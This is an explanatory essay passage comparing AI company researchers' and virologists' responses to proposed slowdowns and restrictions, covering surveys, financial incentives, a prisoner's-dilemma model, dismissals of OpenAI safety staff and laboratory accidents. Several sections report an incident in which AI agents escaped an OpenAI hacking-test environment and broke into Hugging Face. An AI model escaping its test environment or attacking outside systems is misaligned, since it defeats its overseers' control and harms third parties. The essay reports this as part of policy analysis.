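Concern about the technology is part of the official purpose of several frontier AI companies. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before the company began in 2010. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and would help it instead. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with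 safety as a central aim.

Worry about AI could therefore lead a researcher to join one of these companies, where they would probably find that talking about the danger was normal. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, including seven current and four former employees of frontier companies and nine academics. All the current employees said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that their companies encouraged these discussions. One was impressed that the leaders raised the subject themselves.

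Academics described a very different culture. A professor said that academics treat criticism as a sign of knowledge. One PhD student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors, risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This resembles the second kind of boundary work, in which scientists exclude an idea by treating it as unscientific. Company researchers also set themselves apart from academics, and one of them thought academics were less well informed about AI than many politicians.

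Of the 25 people interviewed, 20 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many saw it as a risk that makes the others worse, because AI could improve faster than people can understand or regulate it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth and more often expected major obstacles, such as AI struggling to produce truly original ideas, while most company researchers saw a fairly clear path.

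Despite their concern, the interviewees were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crossed them. Some thought a precise limit would miss the real danger and a vague one would be impossible to enforce. Almost all favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Like the life scientists of 2007, they found it easier to support disclosure than a rule that could stop the work.

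Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through papers on self-improving AI, and recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. The 20 out of 25 is therefore not an estimate for AI researchers in general. The interviews are more useful for showing how company staff and academics explain their disagreement.

The companies' missions may help explain why so many employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" without wanting a halt. Someone who joined Anthropic to make AI safe can support a coordinated slowdown as part of that job. A permanent ban would be much harder to accept because it would mean that nobody should be doing the job.

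Virologists also see themselves as protecting the public, but from viruses that evolve in nature, and they consider their experiments part of the defence. If they agreed that the experiments were more dangerous than natural viruses, they would have to give up that view of their work. They would also be criticising people they know, because few laboratories do the riskiest research. An AI researcher can warn about AI in general without accusing any colleague of recklessness.

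### Identity or evidence?

A simpler explanation is that people disagree because they have seen different evidence. Company researchers work with models that outsiders cannot use. One former employee told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies had watched AI improve for years and seen repeated arguments against further progress fail. Virologists, too, know their laboratories from experience, while many of their critics know about accidents mostly from reports.

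In AI, evidence probably explains a good part of the disagreement. While still working at Google, Geoffrey Hinton came to think that dangerous AI could arrive much sooner than expected, and he left in 2023 to speak freely about it, so a new employer cannot have caused the change. If the November 2026 survey reflects a real shift among AI researchers, that would also fit this explanation, because much more of the evidence was public by then.

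But evidence can't easily explain the differences between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all work at the frontier and presumably see similar evidence, yet the estimated share of staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" was about five times as high at Anthropic as at Google DeepMind. Two likely reasons are that Anthropic puts more emphasis on safety and that its chief executive had signed.

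It is also unclear whether people closer to the technology are more convinced of its power. The University College London team that surveyed AI researchers in 2024 found more uncertainty among those closest to the technology, Tech Brew reported. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China mostly doubted an intelligence explosion and that Chinese AI companies concentrated on applications. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, building advanced AI does not by itself make people expect an intelligence explosion.

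In virology, most of the important evidence has been public for years, and experts still disagree. The hosts of *This Week in Virology* knew about the accidents at government laboratories, since the show's description of the 2014 episode lists them alongside the Cambridge Working Group. Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025) brought together Arturo Casadevall of Johns Hopkins and Simon Wain-Hobson, an emeritus professor at the Pasteur Institute, because they held different views on gain-of-function experiments. Both are specialists who had followed the dispute for more than a decade, so a lack of information or expertise does not explain their disagreement well. Neither does professional identity, since both spent their careers in laboratory science. They may weigh the same risks and benefits differently.

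New evidence slightly changed some virologists' views. In August 2020, Casadevall and Michael Imperiale conceded that opponents of the experiments had been right in one respect, because the world had proved unprepared for a pandemic. They still defended the research. Covid-19 had shown how bad a pandemic could be without showing how likely a laboratory was to start one.

People who change employers could help separate these explanations, especially if someone interviewed them before the move, soon after it and again years later. A third possibility to test is that companies mostly hire people who already agree with them.

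| | If evidence matters most | If identity matters most | If hiring matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| After joining a frontier company | Views change soon after seeing unreleased models | Views move gradually towards those of colleagues | Little change |
| After leaving for a university | Views last until the inside knowledge is out of date | Views move towards those of the new colleagues | Little change |
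| When the inside evidence becomes public | Outsiders move towards insiders' views | Much of the gap remains | Much of the gap remains |

The existing examples are too few or too messy to decide between competing explanations. The four former company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was, but they may have left because they already disagreed with their colleagues. Dean Ball became more supportive after joining OpenAI, but the proposal had also changed by then. Changes of field would be informative in virology, for example if researchers who moved from influenza to cancer became more willing to restrict the kind of experiments they used to do. They could also become more willing because they had less to lose, so one would need to ask whether they now thought the experiments were more dangerous or only minded the restrictions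 less.

An experiment could test more directly whether it matters who makes a rule. Researchers could show virologists the same restriction and tell a randomly chosen half that the American Society for Microbiology had proposed it, and the other half that Congress had. They could do the same with AI researchers, naming a company or a government agency as the proposer. If support differed, some of the gap might come from a reasonable belief that a professional society would apply the rule more competently. To rule that out, the researchers would have to put the same panel of experts in charge in both versions.

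## How do money and careers shape these views?

Financial self-interest is a simpler explanation than professional identity, but alone it predicts the opposite of what happened. Staff at frontier AI companies have far more money at stake than virologists do, yet more than a thousand of them asked for a way to slow their own industry, while many virologists objected to a pause that affected 18 projects. Who loses work or money, and when, seems to matter more than how much is at stake. The virologists lost funding at once, but signing the July 2026 statement didn't require AI staff to give up any work or money.

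### What a pause costs virologists

Undark reported that the riskiest virus experiments in the United States have historically depended on NIH money. A laboratory that loses an NIH grant for such work has few other sources of funding. Grants also pay many students and junior researchers, who usually did not choose the disputed experiments.

Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, thinks unpredictable rules are especially hard on trainees. A student may be two or three years into a project when enforcement changes because of an election or bad press. The student then doesn't know whether a journal will take the work, or whether publishing it will bring personal attacks.

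Seema Lakdawala, also at Emory, got into serious trouble over her research without proposing a forbidden experiment. She cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015. Two years later she received some bird flu viruses that had been weakened for safety. The university's biosafety officers insisted the viruses were on the government's list of tightly controlled agents and brought the police to confiscate them. The FBI phoned her, and she hired a lawyer. She says the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses weren't dangerous, while the university says it followed all appropriate procedures. Lakdawala calls her experience extreme, but it changed what she is willing to study. "I'm not putting myself out there," she told Undark.

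Other researchers faced smaller disruptions. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois had a grant on hold for a few months, although he considered his influenza strain low-risk. Andrew Pekosz's work on seasonal influenza stopped entirely, and he suspects grant reviewers mistook it for something dangerous.

The anonymous scientist whose Covid-19 proposal the government rejected in July 2024 mostly lost time. Expert reviewers had judged the project worth funding, but the NIH sent it to the special review panel over the team's objections. With no template to follow, the team spent hundreds of hours on documents, guessing at what the panel wanted. The rejection came 29 months after the application, nearly half the length of a five-year doctorate. A large laboratory can rely on other grants during such a wait, but a small one may have to lay off staff.

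These five people agreed to talk to a journalist, so they may have had worse experiences than most. They mostly describe error, delay and uncertainty. Their accounts help explain why virologists oppose broad or slow rules, but not why some opposed any limit on types of experiments.

### What a slowdown would cost AI company staff

If a whole company slowed down, its researchers would probably keep their salaries, because it would still need people to serve customers and work on safety, but their shares would be at greater risk of losing value.

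Anthropic is about to make its shares much easier to sell. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out a plan to list on Nasdaq, with some existing shareholders selling part of their holdings. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and observers expect OpenAI to follow in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

An AI researcher's shares can be worth more than most people earn in a lifetime. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 when it was a much smaller business, had nearly $2 million in shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. That is about $3 million per employee if the company had about 5,600 employees, as Andrew Trask's rough figures from July imply. Revenue isn't pay, but it helps explain why the shares can be worth so much.

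Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford a short pause far more easily than a university laboratory could. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, so a long pause could leave it paying for machines it had planned to use for training. Investors would suffer too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI.

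OpenAI is also under pressure to grow. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (August 2026) described a new leadership team meant to help the company overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. The heads of safety and ethics announced they were leaving in the same week as two senior business executives. Axios attributed the recent changes mainly to strategy, and the timing doesn't show that the heads of safety and ethics left over safety.

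### Why would AI shareholders want a slower pace?

There are at least four possible explanations, and several could be true of the same person. Employees may be sincerely afraid. They may have asked for something that hasn't yet required them to give anything up. They may want rules that would burden their rivals more. Or they may be willing to slow down only if everyone does.

People who give up money provide the best evidence of sincerity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but an industry-wide slowdown would probably reduce their value. Researchers who resigned from Google over safety are less clear examples because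 they had worked there for years and their shares had presumably already vested.

Coxon's sacrifice in leaving shows that some insiders mean what they say. But most of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" stayed, so his choice is weak evidence of what they would give up.

The idea that the request had no drawbacks for the companies fits the July statement well. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, and a company can easily endorse a text it helped to write. This explanation works less well for what came later. Dario Amodei called for an actual slowdown while preparing to sell shares, Altman's support for that call helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, and both companies have since delayed some of their own work. These actions did have drawbacks for the companies, though much smaller ones than going a year without new models.

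It is harder to test whether support for rules is self-interested, because almost any company could benefit from some version of a slowdown. The leading company benefits if everyone freezes, and a company that is behind benefits if the leader slows and it can catch up. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a few weeks' delay could hurt the top Chinese companies less than the leading American one, especially if the agreement left room to catch up. The post compared this to Cold War nuclear arms talks, in which the Soviet Union had reason to accept a freeze that preserved a small American lead because it might have lost an unlimited race badly. So if Anthropic's staff and Elon Musk both support a slowdown, self-interest is a weak explanation of either position because it can explain both.

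One part of Anthropic's share filing counts against the idea that it only wants to hold back others. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. The law that Amodei proposed in November would limit the speed of that work.

The same filing supports the fourth explanation. Anthropic told investors that it would accept outside evaluators by itself, but that the rest of its pacing plan had to apply across the industry. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so this is better evidence of its intentions than a petition. (Mowshowitz also found that the filing barely mentions the risk of human extinction, which makes it look as if the company describes the danger differently to people who might buy its shares.)

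### A game between two companies

A simple game shows why companies might want a slowdown and still not slow down. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow or race, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Axios called the AI companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by slowing together.

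If that label is right, trust can't solve the problem. A would race even if it were certain that B would slow, because racing would give it 4 instead of 3. A company in this position might promise to slow down if its rivals did, but it would gain by breaking the promise.

A penalty can change this. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a company that races while the other slows, and the company then loses *F* points. On average, racing alone now gives 4 − *qF*, which is less than 3 whenever *qF* is greater than 1. The penalty therefore has to be more than 2 points if inspectors catch half of all violations, and more than 10 if they catch one in ten.

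Once *qF* exceeds 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance problem. Mutual slowing is stable because neither company gains by being the only one to race. Mutual racing is also stable, because a company that slows alone still gets 0 instead of 1, and nobody punishes either company when both race.

How much trust does this take? If A thinks that B will slow with probability *p*, slowing gives A an average of 3*p*. Racing gives *p*(4 − *qF*) + (1 − *p*). Slowing is the better choice when

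*p* > 1 / *qF*

When *qF* is 2, A has to think there is more than a 50% chance that B will slow, but when *qF* is 10, a 10% chance is enough. So better inspection and larger penalties reduce how much companies need to trust each other.

A law could go further by punishing racing even when both companies do it. Racing would then give 4 − *qF* or 1 − *qF*, and with *qF* above 1, each company would do better by slowing, whatever the other did. Mutual racing would no longer be stable, and neither company would have to trust the other. A company that sincerely wants a slowdown therefore has good reason to prefer a law to a private agreement.

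An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, set out four ways for developers to pause when a model fails safety tests: voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement among themselves, through a shared auditor, or because the law requires it. In the game, public pressure is a small and uncertain *F*, a shared auditor raises *q*, and a legal duty can raise both.

Both numbers are low at present. Evaluators working inside a company could raise *q* by noticing that it was training a model it had promised not to train, but no American law punishes a company for racing. Antitrust law may even penalise companies for agreeing to slow down.

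### Fear as a penalty

Companies that are afraid enough of what they are building might face an assurance problem even without inspectors, meaning each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* for two rival states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assumed that a state that races runs a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both sides.

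Under the same assumption, racing alone in the two-company game gives 4 points minus 15% of the loss from a catastrophe. That falls below 3 once the loss exceeds about 6.7 points, a little over twice the value of slowing together. Someone who expects a lost race to end in bankruptcy and a catastrophe to end in human extinction would surely put the loss higher than that. When that person says "we will slow down if they do," it is a sincere statement of self-interest. But mutual racing is still stable, because slowing alone doesn't stop the other company from causing the catastrophe.

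In Roussel and colleagues' fuller model, the outcome also depends on how close the rivals are. When they are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe enough, racing is the only stable outcome. When one is ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower tries to overtake. Mutual restraint becomes easier if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues thought the room for a stable moratorium was still limited but growing as people became more worried.

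The model has only two players, takes its 15% from surveys whose answers depend heavily on wording, and assumes a pause is perfectly safe. Its most useful lesson for companies is that they need to agree about the danger. If one company's leaders think catastrophe is very unlikely, they still face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and a rival whose leaders fear catastrophe can't safely rely on them to pause.

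The companies call for a slowdown but keep releasing models. The best single explanation is probably that each would slow down only if all the others did. A company that helps others check on it is more likely to mean this, since one that only wanted an excuse to continue would have little reason to let in evaluators who might take that excuse away.

### A pledge to stop together

Employees could also try to solve the assurance problem without their employers. In May 2026 a LessWrong post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a pledge that would take effect once at least N employees at every frontier company had signed it. Signers would then stop working on "AI model advancement" for at least K months. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The post left both numbers open and proposed a survey to find out what employees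 would accept.

A website would verify where signatories worked but keep their names secret until enough people had signed. Meanwhile, it would show the number of signatories at each company without naming the company. The list of companies included Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, as well as Meta, xAI and the three leading American developers.

The design addresses the fear of stopping alone. Signers have to stop only if enough others sign, so no one should face the worst outcome in the game, slowing down while everyone else races. Anyone who would truly stop if enough colleagues did has little reason not to sign.

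But once the pledge took effect, a researcher could quietly continue, or claim that ordinary work was safety research, and lose only some reputation. People who kept their word would bear most of the penalties. They could lose their jobs, and some couldn't afford months without pay. Foreign staff on common work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might also face attention from their government. Even the secrecy is uncertain, because the post proposes no risk-free way to verify a work email address.

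N, the number of signatories needed at each company, is also a problem. If it were 100, the signatories at Anthropic could be less than 2% of the staff, and the company might carry on without them. A number high enough to stop a company's work would be very hard to reach at every company, and a shortfall at one would block the pledge. The July statement asked for much less, and only 18 of its first-day signatories were from outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A pledge that also needed xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would almost certainly have failed.

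A walkout by researchers would also slow progress less as AI does more of the research. In the comments, one reader argued that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, and the author agreed that researchers may be losing their chance to have a major effect.

The proposal would still be useful as a test of opinion. Pledging to give up months of work, even conditionally, is much better evidence of support for a pause than signing a request for the option to pause. If hardly anyone made the pledge, that would be informative too, and the author thought it would strengthen the case for governments to act instead.

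### The dismissals at OpenAI

Virologists who spoke publicly about restrictions on their research often feared harassment from strangers. Felicia Goodrum, a lead author of the 2023 commentary defending virology, told Undark that many colleagues had grown reluctant to speak because of harassment, including messages saying that people should be dead. For a researcher who speaks up alone at an AI company, the more obvious threat is the employer, which controls the researcher's job, unvested shares and access to the models.

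Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Balesni had worked on the same investigation. A week later, the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that Wang had coined the term "pacing" used in the July statement, and that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the statement by then.

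Each of them described a different reason for the dismissal:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
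- **Wang** said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared a memo in which a research leader agreed with the three researchers' safety recommendations.

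Constantin (2026) later wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) added that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. The researchers deny sharing confidential information.

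Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Disappearing messages look suspicious to an employer, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks, since the authorities arrested one of its engineers that month for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. But it has not published any specific violation, and two of the three say it objected to conversations that were part of their work.

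The effect on their former colleagues depends more on what those colleagues believe about the dismissals than on what actually happened. The three dismissed researchers wrote that if conduct that is normal one month can get someone dismissed the next, everyone has to guess where the limit is. OpenAI's safety staff could become overcautious, as some universities did during the 2014 funding pause, and avoid outside evaluators even when the company permits contact. So far, the evidence for this chilling effect comes mainly from the dismissed researchers.

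Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also cited a report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. If the report is accurate, they put commercial deadlines ahead of a warning that turned out to be right.

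### Contracts and legal protection

In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team, for alleged leaks (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). In January 2026 it fired a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that cases like this discourage other staff because almost nobody can prove retaliation.

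Kokotajlo's case is clearer because the terms were in a contract. To keep his nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024, he had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, but did not lose them because OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

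These agreements also weaken the evidence about what AI researchers think. If critics have to choose between speaking and keeping their shares, the public will hear from fewer of them, and mostly from those who are unusually worried or can afford the loss.

The law offers limited help to AI researchers who raise concerns, because American protections for private-sector whistleblowers mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worries these researchers is legal. California's SB 53 protects some safety warnings, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if it is legal. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris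 Coons proposed amending the annual defence bill to include nearly identical protections that also cover contractors.

Such a law would help an employee who warned officials that a model might break out of its test environment. It might not have helped Korbak and Balesni, who say they were talking to outside experts as part of their jobs, not blowing the whistle.

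## What do accidents and publicity change?

Accidents seem to change what governments do more than what scientists think. Accidents in 2014 and 2026 gave people who already wanted limits a larger audience, but it is hard to find a scientist who switched sides because of one. Public attacks on individual researchers can make them avoid a subject, which may look like self-restraint to outsiders even if the researchers never thought the work was dangerous.

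### Three accidents in 2014

In June 2014, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax bacteria to other CDC laboratories after a procedure that should have killed them. Some may have survived, and dozens of employees may have been near them without enough protection, but none fell ill. On 1 July, a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s, in a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland. Only two laboratories in the world are supposed to keep that virus. Ten days later, the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally mixed H5N1 into a sample of a milder bird flu and shipped it to a poultry laboratory.

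The Cambridge Working Group met on 14 July and cited all three incidents in its statement. The White House also mentioned recent accidents when it announced the funding pause that October. The bird flu papers of 2011 had caused at least as much alarm, but the government did not order a halt then. The accidents therefore probably helped bring about the pause, though the critics' campaign may have mattered as much.

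The accidents had a much smaller effect on scientists' opinions. Lipsitch and Galvani had made their ethical case against the experiments in May, before the accidents became public, and the founders of Scientists for Science defended the experiments just afterwards. Within a month, both sides were better organised but had not moved closer to agreement.

None of the three accidents involved an attempt to make a pathogen more dangerous. Critics thought this didn't matter, because the accidents showed that trained people in good laboratories make mistakes, and any risk estimate has to include the chance of a mistake. The founders of Scientists for Science thought the remedy was to improve the way badly run laboratories were managed, and a virologist could reasonably resent losing a grant because someone at the CDC had mislabelled a sample.

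### Did the break-in of July 2026 cause the employees' statement?

In July 2026, some AI agents escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and broke into Hugging Face. Employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier" a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Most news reports, including ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), mentioned the two events together, and readers may naturally assume that one caused the other.

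The longer sequence makes that less certain. The dates of the companies' announcements below come from Axios, and the dates of the break-in come from a Reuters report quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that an unreleased model can find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide |
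| 9 July | An OpenAI agent begins to escape |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in |
| 23 July | Representative Ted Lieu introduces a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI |
| 28 July | Employees publish their statement, and Sam Altman says in a podcast that AI development may have to slow |

Nobody has published when the organisers drafted the statement or began to circulate it. The text on its website is dated only "July 2026" and doesn't mention the break-in. The statement is about automated AI research, as was Anthropic's essay in June. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already argued in that essay that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately, which is almost exactly the statement's claim.

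The signatures also suggest that the petition began before the disclosure. The list had 1,134 names on the day it appeared and 1,370 a month later, so the organisers had gathered more than four fifths of them in private. They could have done this in the week after the disclosure, but they would have had to work quickly across four rival companies. The AI Daily Brief did not note talk of a petition among staff until the morning of 28 July, but that only shows when outsiders heard of it.

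By Andrew Trask's rough estimates, the share of staff who signed was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, where the break-in happened. This is only weak evidence that the break-in was not the main cause of the response, because staff at OpenAI may have had other reasons to hold back.

The signatories gave various reasons. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote that "recent events" had shown a need to put more resources into alignment. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, was shocked by the recent pace of progress. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a nonprofit, guessed that many people felt a general unease with several causes. His guess seems the best explanation available. The idea was older than the break-in, but the break-in probably made people more willing to sign and the press more willing to listen.

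Wang (2026), in a hostile account titled *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, attributed the timing to a "premeditated effort" to use the break-in and the statement to win support for a slowdown. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI catastrophe. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the statement, and Wang linked them to effective altruism through past jobs, donations and funders. One of Guidelight's leaders, for example, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016.

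These links show who helped, but not when they began helping or whether they misled anyone who signed. If the campaign was planned before the break-in, the break-in can't have caused it, though the organisers may have timed the campaign to take advantage of it. The signature records could answer most of these questions. Many signatures from before 21 July would show that the campaign did not depend on the disclosure, and a jump in the daily rate afterwards would show how much the disclosure helped.

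### What people learn from an accident

An accident can persuade people without telling them much that is new. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* described this as puzzling, because Altman had read about such risks for years and should have expected something like it. The blogger's explanation was that most people do not accept that a problem is coming until it arrives.

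Before the break-in, Mowshowitz wanted governments and companies to prepare for a slowdown but thought it was too early to force one. Afterward he wanted that preparation more urgently, and he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix its models. He saw the break-in as evidence about OpenAI's safeguards as well as about AI in general.

Accidents can also reassure people when they do little damage. The economist Tyler Cowen apparently took some comfort from how little damage the agents did. The blogger replied that nobody should judge a hurricane by the light rain that arrives first. A small first accident is indeed a poor guide to how bad later ones could be, but it is a better guide to how often safeguards fail. The CDC's anthrax accident also harmed nobody, yet it gave people good reason to doubt the procedures that had allowed it.

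### How Covid-19 made virology partisan

The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 made pathogen research a partisan issue, which no laboratory accident had done. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. That spring, President Trump and some of his officials promoted the idea of a laboratory leak. Many people then judged the idea by who supported it. Republicans in Congress later made Anthony Fauci and the Wuhan grants a main target of their investigations.

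The argument was still going in 2026. A photograph in *Fauci Hearing Brings Renewed Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function Research* (Zdan, 2026) shows Fauci before a Senate committee on 29 July, the day after the government released its ban. A month later, Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on New York's City Council, wrote in the Washington Examiner that Fauci had chosen "omertà over openness" (*On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, 2026). He compared Fauci's enthusiasm for the research to that of teenagers throwing fireworks down a manhole.

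In 2021 *Nature* surveyed scientists who had talked to the media about Covid-19, and 15% of the 321 who replied said they had received death threats. Not all of them were virologists. People with bad experiences may also have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower. Still, the result is consistent with what Felicia Goodrum said about her colleagues' growing reluctance to speak.

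In March 2020, Kristian Andersen and four other scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". In 2023, a House committee released private messages showing that Andersen had thought a laboratory escape quite likely only weeks before publication, and that some doubts persisted afterward. Andersen said that the group had changed its mind as evidence came in, as scientists should. Richard Ebright and other critics of virology thought the paper had misled the public and wanted the journal to retract it.

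Scientists commonly change their minds within weeks, especially about a new virus. The messages did more damage because the paper had expressed so little doubt. A critic who has read them may not accept a virologist's word that a laboratory is safe, and may want someone outside the field to decide. A virologist who has received death threats may see that demand as part of the same attack. Each side's reaction gives the other more reason for distrust, although neither has learned anything about how dangerous a particular experiment is.

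This may be why virologists seemed both more willing to accept limits and more defensive after 2020, most clearly in the 2023 commentary.

AI has not yet divided the parties in this way. On 23 July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican from California each introduced a bill on advanced AI, though Wang found it suspicious that both had received donations from Anthropic. Borelli wanted mandatory reporting of AI incidents and some way to set speed limits, but did not want the government to treat AI as harshly as it had treated gain-of-function research. He trusted the AI employees' warning because they stood to gain most from an unregulated boom. Virologists who defended their own experiments could not earn trust by speaking against their own interests.

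### When Congress attacked individual grants

The most detailed evidence of how researchers respond to public attack comes from another field. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied scientists whose NIH grants became political targets. In July 2003, Representative Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five grants, four of which paid for research on sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the NIH director to justify ten grants, and a staff member then mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later claimed to have written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

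Kempner interviewed 30 of these researchers in 2005 and 2006, then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants the critics had singled out. Eighty-two replied:

- 51% had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of later applications.
- 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them.
- 7% had redesigned studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities.
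- Four people had changed careers or countries because of the controversy.

(The paper's summary reports that a quarter had eliminated whole topics, but that figure seems to include the 7% who only redesigned their studies.)

Most of the researchers continued their work but disguised it. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH staff often recommended such rewording. This helps explain why 55% thought the agency had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, while only 34% thought their own chances of funding had fallen.

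The attack made some people more determined. About 10% felt proud to be on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some called it a "badge of honor" and a reason to finish the work and publicise it. But these researchers also censored themselves, so publicity may make the same scientists both more defensive and more compliant.

The researchers in the study were describing their own motives two or three years after the controversy, and Kempner did not claim to have proved that it caused the changes. Three people declined to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk, so the sample could be biased in either direction. Everyone in the sample had won large grants, and students and junior researchers may have reacted more strongly.

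The 2026 ban gives virologists who are worried about losing grants a reason to stop writing "gain of function". Few of the relevant papers used the phrase even before the ban, and if virologists drop it, officials who search for it would find even less of the research that concerns them. Dishonest wording is riskier for scientists now than it was in 2003, because they must state in writing whether their work could be dangerous. But as Kempner warned, oversight that researchers experience as an attack can still make science less transparent.

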